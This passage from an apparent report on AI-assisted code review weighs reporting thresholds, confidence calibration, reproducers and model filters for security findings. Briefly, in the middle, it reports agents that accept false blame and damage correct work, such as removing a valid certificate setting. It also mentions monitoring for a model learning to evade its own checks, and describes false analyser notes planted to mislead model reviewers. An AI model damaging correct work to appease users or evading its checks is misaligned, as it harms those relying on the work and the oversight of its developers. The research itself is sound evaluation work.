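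Basque and colleagues write in their introduction that invented vulnerabilities harmed some experts, but their detailed results don't give the expertise of these three people. One expert admitted "relying a bit too much on the LLM support" and sometimes missing important details as a result, but another recognised that a memory error reported by the LLM wasn't real.

Participants who used the vulnerability search more tended to score lower, but this doesn't show that the search caused it, since people who were already struggling had more reason to try it. Twenty of the 96 explanations contained at least one misunderstanding, ten with the LLM and ten without, but only people with the LLM described something that wasn't there.

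The models in the experiment, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones probably invent fewer flaws. That would reduce wasted hours, but it wouldn't make each invented flaw easier to refute.

### Do the people who gain most check least well?

Different experiments each support part of this claim. Novices gained more than experts in reverse engineering, and they understood less of the program when they worked alone. The PhD students in Biolo and colleagues' pilot said they trusted the LLM in areas they didn't understand. Some of Braz and colleagues' reviewers missed the MD5 flaw because they didn't know MD5 was weak, and for the same reason they wouldn't reject a patch that used it.

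But none of these experiments measured both how much people gained and how many wrong suggestions they caught. Papotti and colleagues planted wrong patches but tested only students. Iannone and colleagues included professionals but gave them no wrong patches. Basque and colleagues compared novices with experts, but did not control which errors the LLM made, and got three clear cases. The claim is plausible and fits the cost model, but is largely untested for security fixes.

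Experts may not always check more either. A professional who could check a patch quickly may skip the check because the patch has passed its tests. Iannone and colleagues suspect that the professionals in their study did this.

Expertise also covers more than one skill. The Microsoft developers in Steenhoek and colleagues' study could reject some false alarms without deep knowledge of security, because they knew their own code. To catch the faulty fix at line 212, a reviewer has to know that the function adds a zero byte and think to try a name that exactly fills the block. The library's maintainer may well know about the zero byte but not think to try that name, while a security specialist who has never seen the library might think of the name but not know about the zero byte.

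## Showing, withholding or labelling uncertain findings

An AI review tool usually generates more findings than it reports. Its designer sets a reporting threshold, and reviewers see only the findings whose estimated probability of being real meets that threshold. Raising it saves reviewers from checking some false findings but also hides some real flaws.

### One tool at three thresholds

Suppose a team sends 1,000 changes to an AI reviewer, and 20 of them contain one security flaw each. Every finding concerns a different change. A check takes half an hour and always gives the right answer, and each false alarm costs another quarter of an hour in interruptions. All the figures are invented:

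| Threshold | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | False alarms | Precision | Hours spent | Net hours if a flaw caught saves 5 | Net hours if it saves 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 2 | 102 | 15% | 85.5 | 4.5 | 814.5 |
| Medium | 12 | 8 | 28 | 30% | 27 | 33 | 573 |
| High | 7 | 13 | 3 | 70% | 5.75 | 29.25 | 344.25 |

The medium threshold is best if catching a flaw saves 5 hours, and the low one is best if it saves 50.

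Lowering the threshold from medium to low adds 80 findings, of which 6 (7.5%) are true. That share is below the 14% break-even for a saving of 5 hours, but well above the 1.5% break-even for a saving of 50 hours. If each check takes 4 hours, the break-even for a saving of 50 hours rises to 8.5%, and the medium threshold is best again.

Models differ widely in how readily they reject code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* cites a test in which 12 current models reviewed hardware designs and rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, so the models that raised more false alarms caught few additional faults. Rejection rates also depend on what the models are asked to do. In the paper's own experiment, models that gave only a verdict rejected 3.7% of correct programs and missed 1.0% of buggy ones. When they also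 had to explain and fix the problem, they rejected 5.9% and missed 0.8%.

### Why OpenAI put precision first

Before releasing a code reviewer, OpenAI studied the trade-off between missed and invented bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out errors in short pieces of code. Critiques that raised more problems were more likely to catch a bug that people had planted, but also more likely to report one that did not exist. The researchers generated many candidate critiques, added a bonus to each one's quality score for every problem it raised, and chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus led to fewer missed bugs but more invented ones.

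OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people working with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as comprehensive as the model's own, with fewer invented bugs. It also reports that some people made mistakes after reading about bugs that didn't exist. OpenAI didn't know which CriticGPT setting would help people most.

Trębacz and colleagues traded some recall for precision in the reviewer they described in December 2025, but they also found a way to improve both. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review helped further. Better evidence can reduce both missed problems and false alarms, whereas a threshold can only trade one for the other.

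Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments, and over 80% of reactions to the comments were positive. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

Other companies made the same choice. GitHub aimed for thoroughness when it started building its reviewer in 2024, but now says "silence is better than noise". While testing its security scanner, OpenAI cut the false positive rate by more than half and the rate of exaggerated severity ratings by more than 90%. It also reports that open-source maintainers asked for fewer false positives. Neither company said in its announcement how many real flaws the stricter settings hid.

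### What a changed line proves

A code change after a comment is weak evidence that the comment was right. *BitsAI-CR* (2025) tracks how many of the lines flagged by another deployed reviewer later change, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the comments caused the changes. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) notes that developers may edit the same line for unrelated reasons. Trębacz and colleagues say that code authors "address" the comments, which suggests a closer link, but don't explain how they established it.

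Even a change made because of a comment may have been unnecessary. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, often helped authors respond to the reviewer, and such agents can accept blame too readily. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents correct work and then falsely blamed it for a problem. Of the 14 models tested, the worst model damaged correct work in 60% of runs. One agent removed a website's valid certificate setting even though it had recognised that this would disable secure connections.

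Mao and colleagues designed the tasks so that the agents couldn't tell from the files they had whether the accusation was true. In code review, an agent can test many comments, so it may accept fewer false ones. But the experiment shows that an agent's edit is poor evidence that the complaint was justified.

Presentation also affects how often people act on findings. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* found that comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were short, contained code, or came from a review someone had requested. A designer could therefore raise the rate of code changes without making the findings more accurate.

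A comment may be right even if nobody changes the code in response. In a talk about the tool, Trębacz described several cases where a comment seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed it was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to assess comments also found it hard to judge those on code they didn't maintain.

Researchers make the same mistake when they count false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* first measured a false alarm rate of 16%, using labels that had already passed an audit. Closer examination then found defects in 79 of the programs labelled correct, and the rate fell to 5.9%. If one program in ten is buggy, this correction raises the estimated share of the models' rejections that are right from 41% to about 65%.

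Reactions are even easier to misread, because not everyone reacts. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. If they marked only one in ten of the incorrect findings, almost 10% of all findings could have been wrong.

OpenAI's results are still good evidence that developers found the tool useful. The 52.7% is far above the 0.9% to 19.2% for valid comments from earlier tools in open-source projects, although the two studies counted changes differently. OpenAI chose to accept missed flaws as a tradeoff, but neither the code changes nor the reactions measure how many the reviewer missed.

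### When a missed flaw costs more than a false alarm

Security teams have a good reason to choose a lower threshold. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) argue in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* that a missed vulnerability can lead to a data breach or let an attacker run code remotely, while a false alarm only takes time to review.

Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, use a standard formula to turn this argument into a threshold. A reviewer who must accept or reject a patch should reject it when:

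chance that the patch is bad ≥ cost of rejecting a good patch / (cost of accepting a bad patch + cost of rejecting a good patch)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If accepting a bad patch is ten times as harmful as the other mistake, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%.

The study tested four AI reviewers on 720 patches, half of which had failed their tests. Its main system combined each reviewer's estimate with a second model's and then applied the formula. When approving a bad patch counted the same as rejecting a good one, the system accepted between 58% and 68% of the patches, depending on the reviewer. When approving a bad patch counted ten times as much, it accepted none. Rejecting every patch avoids approving a bad one, but leaves people with as much code to review as before. A very low threshold for rejection therefore helps only if the model can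 be confident enough about some patches to clear them. This would be easier in most real projects, which would have a smaller share of bad patches. The labels also recorded only whether patches passed their tests, not whether they were secure.

Defenders of precision reply that a tool catches nothing if people ignore it. In the invented example with a saving of 50 hours, the low threshold gains 814.5 hours if reviewers check every finding. If they tire of false alarms and check a random 70%, it gains about 570 hours and no longer beats the medium threshold. Google's engineers lost confidence in FindBugs in much the same way.

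The two sides partly have different code in mind. A missed flaw in a login page can do far more harm than one in a script that only its author runs, so a tool can reasonably use a different threshold for reporting problems in each. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its pull request reviewer, explains how a team can write such rules. In one example, the tool reports problems in a folder of scripts only if they are severe and nearly certain. A team could likewise ask for more speculative findings about its login code.

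The threshold also depends on whether a person will read the findings. OpenAI uses automated checks when it trains models to write code. These checks can produce many more false alarms, because nobody has to investigate them, and can use information about the task that a deployed AI reviewer wouldn't have. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to pass an over-sensitive checker may learn to write overly cautious or stylised output, so they separately train the reviewer that people use.

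### Labels for doubtful findings

A tool can show a doubtful finding with a label instead of hiding it. Anthropic's pull request reviewer sorts findings into "Important", "Nit" (a minor complaint) and "Pre-existing" (a bug that was there before the change). A team can limit the number of nits per review and ask for a count of the rest. Developers who run the review on their own machines can also choose an effort level. The lowest level reports only the findings the model is most confident in, while higher levels cover more possible problems.

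Severity is how much a finding would matter if true, which is part of S in the cost model, while confidence is an estimate of p. A finding that has a 10% chance of being true and would save 50 hours if it were is worth 5 hours on average, before subtracting the time spent checking it. One that has a 90% chance and would save 12 minutes is worth about 11 minutes. If each check takes half an hour, the reviewer should check the first finding and skip the second, but a list sorted by confidence would put the second one first.

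Current tools don't always show both severity and confidence. *Claude Security*, Anthropic's product page for its codebase scanner, advertises both ratings. The fields listed in *Use Claude Security*, a help page, include severity and a section called "Why Claude believes it", but no confidence rating.

Putting doubtful findings in a separate queue preserves them without interrupting developers. In the example with 1,000 changes, the team could post the 10 surest findings on the pull requests and have a security specialist check the next 30 in a weekly review. It could check the other 80 only where the code handles logins or files from untrusted sources. People may ignore the queue, as they ignored Google's FindBugs dashboard, so someone needs to be responsible for it.

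#### Can reviewers rely on a model's confidence?

Confidence ratings are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the findings rated at 80% are true. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average across a range of general tasks.

Siddiq and colleagues studied security more directly, by asking three models how likely their own code was to be secure. They counted the outputs that were insecure even though the model had rated them at least 80% likely to be secure. When the models patched real vulnerabilities in whole repositories, these made up 70% to 83% of outputs, depending on the model. For short, self-contained programs, the share was 9% to 17%, though another table in the paper gives 18% to 38%.

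These figures probably exaggerate the problem for AI review. Two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are small and old, and the models were judging their own code, which is different from reporting flaws in someone else's. The researchers also counted code as insecure if it failed its functional tests, although for the short programs they had told the models to assume the code passed them. Still, the large gap between short programs and repositories is a reason to distrust confidence ratings that a vendor has tested only on small examples.

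To be useful, ratings have to separate true findings from false ones as well as be calibrated. At Tencent, 24% of the alarms were real, so a tool that rated every alarm at 24% would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which to check. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) explains that systems which accept confident predictions and pass the rest to a person depend on confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones, and that vulnerability detectors can be highly confident in wrong answers. *UntrustVul* (2025) found that older detectors' confidence was inadequate for identifying untrustworthy alerts.

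*X-LocVul* (2026), an audit of vulnerability detection in C and C++, found that a threshold chosen on code from one period could become unusable later, even though the model still ranked the code better than chance. The audit recommends recording when and on what data a team last tested its threshold, and reporting a "false-assurance rate", which counts confident outputs whose evidence is wrong or doesn't support them.

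Telling a model about costs can also distort its estimates. Kudum and colleagues asked each reviewer for the chance that a patch would fail, first with equal costs in the prompt and then with the ten-to-one ratio. The change in costs should have affected only the decision, but the probability estimates also moved, by an average of 14 to 17 percentage points, some up and some down. Much of this was ordinary variation between runs, but for three of the four reviewers, the estimates moved clearly more than they did when the researchers repeated the same prompt.

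With the ten-to-one ratio in the prompt, all four reviewers made decisions that led to greater losses than rejecting every patch would have. Applying the same threshold to the estimates they gave with a one-to-one ratio reduced the losses for all four. A designer can therefore do better by asking the model only for a probability and letting ordinary code apply the threshold. If a tool also reports its confidence, this is a reason to be cautious about steering it with written instructions, which OpenAI and Anthropic both allow.

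Little research has tested whether people use confidence labels well when they review code, but the cost model shows how an inaccurate label could waste their time. In the earlier example with half-hour checks, a finding with a 60% chance of being true was worth checking, but one with a 95% chance was not. If the tool labels a 60% finding as 95%, the reviewer skips the check and loses 0.7 hours on average. A label that makes people stop checking has to be more accurate than one that only helps them decide what to check first.

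### When the review comes back clean

Withholding findings creates another risk, because teams may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. Such reviews are common. OpenAI's reviewer makes no comments on 64% of changes written entirely by Codex, and Anthropic's finds nothing in 69% of changes under 50 lines. When Anthropic's tool finds nothing, it updates the pull request to show that it detected no issues.

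The developer sees the same "no issues" message at every threshold, but it should be more reassuring when the threshold is low. In the invented example, 2% of all changes contain a flaw. Among changes with a clean AI review, the share is 0.2% at the low threshold (2 flaws in 880 clean changes), 0.8% at the medium one and 1.3% at the high one.

A high threshold also makes over-reliance more dangerous. Suppose people reviewing without AI would find half of the 20 flaws. At the high threshold, the AI reviewer catches 7 and leaves 13 in changes that look clean. If people still find half of those, the team catches between 13 and 14. If the clean results make people careless and they find fewer than 23% of those 13, the team catches fewer than 10, which is worse than without the AI. At the medium threshold, the AI catches 12, so the team still does better than it would without the AI, even if people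 stop looking for anything else.

Trębacz said in the talk that people had already started relying on the reviewer to verify code, and might take its thumbs-up to mean that a change is safe to deploy. OpenAI tracks how often problems get past the tool and didn't consider this a prominent problem in late 2025. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer changes needed bug fixes after developers merged them, though they give no figures. This is encouraging for ordinary bugs, which users tend to notice, but it is weaker evidence about vulnerabilities, which can stay hidden for years, as the gap in plexus-utils did.

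A clean review may deserve less trust when an AI wrote the code. Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so the reviewer may miss the same flaws as the generator, and OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks. Code authors made changes after 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex-written code, compared with 53% on human-written code, which Trębacz and colleagues take as a sign that the reviewer works about as well on both. But those rates don't account for flaws the reviewer never mentions. When the researchers gave the reviewer less time to think, its recall of known problems fell faster on Codex-written code.

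Results vary between scans, so running the tool again may find something new, but two clean scans from the same model may both have missed the same flaw.

A more informative message could state the threshold, which parts of the code the tool examined, and whether it had withheld any weaker suspicions. At the high threshold in the example, the tool withholds 110 suspicions that it would report at the low one, and 11 of them are real flaws. Most developers could ignore a note that a withheld suspicion relates to their change, but someone changing the login code would have reason to open it.

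## Making findings cheaper to check

Faster checks let a team show reviewers more findings, whereas a higher reporting threshold saves reviewers time by hiding findings from them. If a true finding saves 5 hours, cutting the check from 4 hours to half an hour lowers the break-even precision from 81% to 14%. To reduce checking time, whoever reports a finding can attach evidence that is quick to verify, or other models can examine the findings and remove the bad ones before a person reads them.

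### Evidence that comes with a finding

A good explanation of the overflow at line 212 might say in three sentences that the length in the file can be as high as 255, that the block holds 64 bytes, and that the function that imports phone backups calls the copying code without going through the routine that rejects long names. A reviewer can check each of these facts in the code. The third saves the most work, because the reviewer only has to confirm that this call skips the routine instead of searching for one that does. A paragraph about how attackers exploit memory corruption takes just as long to read and gives the reviewer nothing to check.

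A proposed patch shows where the reporter thinks the fault lies, and a two-line patch is often quicker to read than the report. Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends maintainers proposed fixes with its reports (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). But a patch also makes it easier for maintainers to accept a finding without checking it. A test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards is better evidence, and the project can keep it to catch the flaw if it returns.

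Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, grade the evidence for a finding on a six-level scale. The right-hand column is not part of their scale and adds what each level leaves undecided:

| Level | Evidence | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | A model reports the flaw | Everything |
| T1 | The same model rereads the code in a new session and stands by the report | Mistakes the model makes both times |
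| T2 | A model that didn't find the flaw reviews the report and doesn't refute it | Mistakes the models share |
| T3 | A script reproduces the problem on a local copy | Whether real installations are exposed |
| T4 | The same script works on the vulnerable code and fails on the patched code | Whether other attacks get past the patch |
| T5 | The maintainer confirms the flaw, or it has a CVE identifier | How urgent the fix is |

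Galea Curmi and Wilde require T3 before they send a finding to a maintainer. Everything below that level is somebody's reading of the code.

### What a running reproducer proves

When a reproducer runs, the reviewer knows that the behaviour occurs in that version of the program, with those settings, on that machine. If the script feeds the program a file as a user would, instead of calling the faulty function directly, the reviewer also knows that no length check in another file prevents the crash.

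A reproducer shows that a flaw can be triggered on one machine, but an attacker may not be able to trigger it on others. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes a flaw in IKEEXT, the Windows service that negotiates keys for encrypted connections. Two network packets make the service release the same piece of memory twice, which can let an attacker take control of it without a password. The attack needs no special timing, so it should be easy to demonstrate in a laboratory. But it works only on machines that an administrator has set up to accept such connections, for example as a VPN server, and a reproducer doesn't show how many of a company's machines are set up that way.

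Galea Curmi and Wilde found a similar case in a gateway that forwards requests to AI providers. A caller could redirect a request to a host of their choice, with the provider's credentials attached, and a script confirmed this on a local copy. An installation is exposed only if its operator hasn't filled in the list of trusted hosts. The researchers add that login checks or network rules outside the code may already block some of the attacks they reproduced. Maintainers' feedback suggested the models usually rated severity too high.

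A working exploit shows the consequences of a flaw more clearly than a crash does. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used the company's scanning system, code-named MDASH, to examine the Linux kernel. They sent 59 reports to the kernel's developers, which led to 38 merged fixes and 33 CVE identifiers. For eight flaws, they demonstrated an attack that gives an ordinary local user full control of the machine. Some of the other flaws may be just as dangerous, since exploits take work to build and the lack of one is weak evidence that a flaw is harmless.

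A threat model records the attackers a project worries about, which can help a machine discard findings that don't matter, even if they have working reproducers. According to *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026), the Apache Software Foundation scanned 230 of its repositories with Claude Mythos 5 over three days in August 2026. The foundation had noticed that even constructive reports could take up too much of its maintainers' time. Its security team had started a threat-modeling effort to give the scans enough context for the output to be worth reading.

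A failed run is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Another of the Windows flaws appears only if one part of the network code reuses memory just after another part has released it. An attacker has to trigger this within a short interval, so a correct script could run many times without causing a crash. On CyberGym, a public benchmark in which AI systems reproduce known vulnerabilities from the source code and a short description, MDASH succeeded on 88.45% of 1,507 tasks. In some of the failed tasks, it reproduced the vulnerability correctly but in an input format that the benchmark didn't accept.

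### Machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof can show that no input causes a problem, whereas a reproducer shows that one input does. Someone states a property, such as "this function never writes outside the block", in a formal language and writes an argument for it in steps small enough for a program called a proof checker to verify. If the checker accepts the argument, nobody has to read it or trust its author, so an AI can write it.

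Someone still has to read what was proved. A proof about the address-book library might show that single-threaded programs using it can't crash with a memory error on any file up to one megabyte. It wouldn't cover multithreaded programs, larger files, or flaws other than memory errors, such as a missing permission check.

A correct proof can be useless if it proves the wrong statement. Suppose a model proves that the address-book library never copies a name longer than 64 bytes. This is true even of the faulty fix that wrote a zero byte outside the block, so a 64-byte name would still cause an overflow. A proof that the function never writes outside the block would rule out that overflow. But a library that rejects every address book would meet that requirement too, so the reviewer would also want a proof that the library loads valid files.

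Reading such statements takes skill, but reviewers can reuse what they learn. To reject a finding by hand, a reviewer has to rule out every route to the flagged line, which is often the slowest part of a check. If the library has a proof that the function never writes outside the block, the reviewer can reject any later report of an overflow there after confirming that the proof covers the current version and the reported conditions. A proof therefore mainly saves time on false findings, whereas a reproducer helps reviewers confirm true ones.

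### How MDASH filters findings

MDASH uses more than 100 specialised AI agents, which run on several different models. The address-book finding would pass through five stages:

1. **Prepare.** The system indexes the code and works out where attackers could get in, partly from the history of past changes. Here it would list address-book import as an entry point.
2. **Scan.** Auditor agents read the code and write up candidate findings with their evidence. One of them reports that line 212 copies a name without checking its length.
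3. **Validate.** Other agents argue for and against the finding. One points out that the routine for opening address books rejects long names, and another replies that the phone-backup import skips this routine.
4. **Deduplicate.** The system merges findings with the same cause. If another auditor has reported a crash in the import function and one patch would fix both, they become one finding.
5. **Prove.** An agent builds a file with a 200-byte name and runs the library on it. For C and C++ the system can use AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports memory errors such as writes outside a block.

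If an auditor reports a flaw and a debater running on a different model can't refute it, Microsoft's system treats the finding as more credible.

The last stage works only for types of flaw that an input can trigger, and it sometimes needs specialist knowledge. Many findings in CLFS, a Windows logging component, looked interesting until someone tried to trigger them, so Microsoft had to write an extension that can build valid CLFS log files. The company describes a finding without a proof as "in practice, an entry on a triage backlog".

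A proof stage, in which a machine tries to reproduce each finding, can make a scan save more time than it takes. At the low threshold in the example with 1,000 changes, the AI reports 18 real flaws and 102 false alarms. If each check takes 4 hours, the team spends about 505 hours, including interruptions, to save 90. Suppose the machine can reproduce 12 of the real flaws and none of the false alarms, and a reviewer needs half an hour to check each of the 12. The team then spends 6 hours to save 60, but six real flaws remain among the 108 findings the machine couldn't reproduce.

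Microsoft tested the whole MDASH system on StorageDrive, a private practice driver it uses to interview security researchers. MDASH found all 21 planted flaws and reported no false ones. But this was a single run on a small program, and a tool whose findings were false 10% of the time would still produce 21 correct ones in a row about one time in nine.

Microsoft also scanned old versions of two Windows components to see whether MDASH would find flaws that people had since confirmed. It found 96% of the 28 known flaws in one component and all 7 in the other. These tests measured only recall, not how many false alarms MDASH raised. Microsoft warns that the results don't predict how many future flaws the system will find.

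### The pilot with six open-source projects

In November 2026, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft presented a pilot that sent 99 checked reports to six open-source projects, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the projects (AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty), and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix before contacting the maintainers privately.

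By November 15, 2026, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release. The share fixed is much higher than on Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 patches for 5,087 findings. The comparison is loose because the six projects all came from a GitHub funding programme and had agreed to take part. They may have had more time for security work than most.

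The researchers spent about two days on each project. The manual checks took roughly an hour per report sent if that means two days of one person's work, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers spent two days on every project. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before work on the fix could begin, and that the new reports made this much more efficient. Even if the maintainers saved all of that time, the total for the 99 reports would be between 50 and 100 hours.

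The filtering may have saved maintainers more time than that. If it removed 1,000 findings that would each have taken half an hour to check, it saved them 500 hours. 商傳媒 doesn't report how many findings were removed or how many of those were real flaws, so we can't estimate the time saved or weigh it against the flaws lost.

People still did much of this checking, and Microsoft and GitHub paid for their work. Anthropic also pays outside firms to review many of its findings. The pilot shows that someone other than the maintainer can do the checking, but it is weaker evidence that machines can do it alone. A Netty maintainer said that fixing flaws is now the hard part and depends on how much time maintainers have.

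### What filters throw away

A filter can let false findings through or reject true ones. Reports about filters tend to emphasise the first error because readers of the output can see it.

The Tencent experiment measured both. Its best filter takes the path that a conventional tool says leads to the bug, along with the conditions the program must meet on the way. A model then looks through the related code to decide whether all of those conditions can hold at once. Du and colleagues tried this with four models. The table reconstructs the counts from their percentages and adds a calculation in which each check takes 15 minutes and each real bug is worth 5 hours:

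| Filter | False alarms removed (of 328) | Real bugs lost (of 105) | Alarms left to check | Net hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 433 | 417 |
| With GPT-4o | 322 (98%) | 26 (25%) | 85 | 374 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 309 (94%) | 13 (12%) | 111 | 432 |
| With Qwen-3-Coder | 322 (98%) | 22 (21%) | 89 | 393 |
| With DeepSeek-R1 | 311 (95%) | 15 (14%) | 107 | 423 |

The GPT-4o filter removed 13 more false alarms than the Claude Opus 4 one, but it also lost 13 more real bugs. With these values, the GPT-4o filter leaves the team worse off than no filter, because the checks already took little time. If each false alarm takes another 15 minutes in interruptions, all four filters are better than none. They would also look better on Tencent's full output, where Du and colleagues put the share of false alarms above 90%. The share in the experiment was lower because they had to leave out many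 false alarms for lack of context.

With only a basic prompt, the four models removed 26% to 52% of the false alarms and lost 16% to 38% of the real bugs. Better evidence about the path greatly reduced false alarms without generally increasing the number of real bugs lost. All four models are old now, but the gap between methods will probably hold up better than the exact figures.

A model can also filter its own findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde used DeepSec, an open-source scanner in which an agent investigates suspicious files and then rechecks each finding in a separate session, without running the code. They ran it twice with each of 12 models and followed up the findings that the models rejected. Of 1,232 explicit rejections, 680 (55%) were correct reports, 541 were false and 11 remained uncertain.

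This sounds worse than it is, because in many cases the model rejected one correct report of a problem but kept another. If each distinct problem is counted once per run, the models kept 3,979 real ones and lost 455, or about 10%. The rejected reports also included 27 real problems that weren't yet on the researchers' list, all of which the researchers reproduced.

The models differed widely:

| Model | Reports not kept | Real ones among them | Distinct real problems kept | False or unresolved share of the security findings that remained |
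|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 6 | 98.2% | 5.9% |
| Opus 5 | 109 | 65 | 93.0% | 15.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 254 | 189 | 91.4% | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 209 | 86 | 79.4% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 100 | 66 | 77.4% | 5.5% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in the last column, but it lost more than a fifth of the real problems it had found, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost fewer than one in fifty. A team that buys a filtered scanner needs both figures. If the share of real problems lost is missing, the team can estimate it by having people check a random sample of the rejected findings.

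The cost model gives a rough estimate that the 1,232 rejections saved reviewers about 750 hours, assuming half an hour per check and a quarter of an hour per interruption. At 5 hours each, the 455 lost problems would have been worth 2,275 hours, so on these assumptions the filter did more harm than good. The filter would break even if each lost problem were worth about 1.7 hours with half-hour checks, or about 11 hours with 4-hour checks. Many of the lost problems may have been worth less than 5 hours, because the figures include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. But the filter probably saved less than 750 hours, because reviewers dismiss duplicates quickly.

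These results all come from about 150 files in one project, and they varied a lot between runs. Models also did much of the later review, although a new problem counted as real only after a script had reproduced it. The scans cost between 1 cent and $2.90 per confirmed vulnerability, excluding the cost of the independent review and the reproductions.

### A model as the judge

Unfiltered findings can be mostly false. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 tools on 24 active open-source projects or parts of projects. The tools were five specialised detectors built on language models, two general coding agents and four conventional analysers. The researchers sampled 6,442 warnings and found that 5,896 (92%) were false.

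That figure combines very different tools. The lowest share of false warnings for any of them was 9% on C and C++ code and 32% on Java. Almost two-thirds of the false warnings occurred because a tool misjudged the role of some point in the program, for example by treating a trusted setting as something an attacker controls. Another 15% occurred because a tool lost track of what happens across several functions. Scans could also be expensive or slow, with one costing $1,248 and one taking more than three days.

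The researchers spent more than 150 hours reading 355 warnings themselves to classify the causes of errors, or about 25 minutes per warning. At that rate, the whole sample would have taken more than 2,700 hours, so they had OpenAI's Codex help with the labels, and people checked a sample of its judgments.

Codex judged the reports and was also one of the tools under evaluation. If it wrongly treats a pattern as dangerous, it may report the pattern when it searches and approve the report when it judges. Tools that make the same mistake would then look more accurate than they are. The human checks limit this problem only to the extent that they catch false reports that Codex approved.

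### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Suppose a finding has a 30% chance of being true. A reviewing model approves 90% of true findings and 20% of false ones. A reproducer works for 60% of true findings and appears to work for 1% of false ones, perhaps because the script crashes for some other reason. These figures are invented, but they show how much each result should change the reader's mind:

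| Result | Chance that the finding is true |
|---|---|
| No further evidence | 30% |
| One model approves the finding | 66% |
| A second model also approves it, and its mistakes are independent of the first model's | 90% |
| A second model also approves it, but it approves 70% of the false findings that the first one approved | 71% |
| A second model also approves it, but it always gives the same verdict as the first | 66% |
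| The reproducer works | 96% |
| The reproducer fails | 15% |

The more the models' mistakes overlap, the less a second approval adds, and if they make the same mistakes it adds almost nothing. The models in a debate may share training data and ways of reasoning, so a team should measure how often they are wrong together before relying on their agreement.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found a weakness shared by models from different companies. They asked 11 model configurations from four vendors to judge 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, taken from before and after a known vulnerability was fixed. Each function came with notes that appeared to come from a static analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others falsely stated that a missing check was present or that a check added by the fix was missing.

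True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. False assurances lowered the share of vulnerabilities detected by 11 points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others, compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it. In their answers, the models disputed false warnings far more often than false assurances.

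In the address-book example, a model told that "the caller limits names to 64 bytes" may clear the code without checking, but it is more likely to check if told that the limit is missing. This matters for a system like MDASH, where some agents argue that a finding is harmless. An agent that wrongly claims a check exists elsewhere gives the kind of false assurance that models tend to accept. Liu and Gao didn't test debates, and they gave the models each function in isolation, so MDASH's agents may do better with a whole codebase to search. The study also measured average tendencies, not whether the models failed on the same functions.

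Telling a model to be more careful didn't reliably help. The best instruction raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the original functions, but the gain didn't hold up on new ones. It worked better to have a model first check each note against the code in a separate session, then show the auditor which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points without reducing it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

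Requiring several models to find the same flaw would also throw away good findings. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, 24 models and their tools found 265 confirmed vulnerabilities. Of these, 38 (14%) were each found by only one model, and the best model found only 60% of the 265 in two runs. A flaw that a single model reports may be a mistake or a real vulnerability that the others missed.

Running the code helps because the result doesn't depend on any model's analysis. If a model has wrongly reported that no check exists, the program will still reject the long name. The model may have written a misleading script, so it is worth also running the script on the patched version and having a person or another agent confirm that the script enters the program as an attacker would. Both steps are usually much quicker than tracing the code.

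Unproved findings remain a problem because, in the example, a failed run still leaves a 15% chance that the flaw is real. That is too low to justify a 4-hour check if finding a real flaw is worth 5 hours of work, but high enough if it is worth 50.

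## How experience of past reports changes trust

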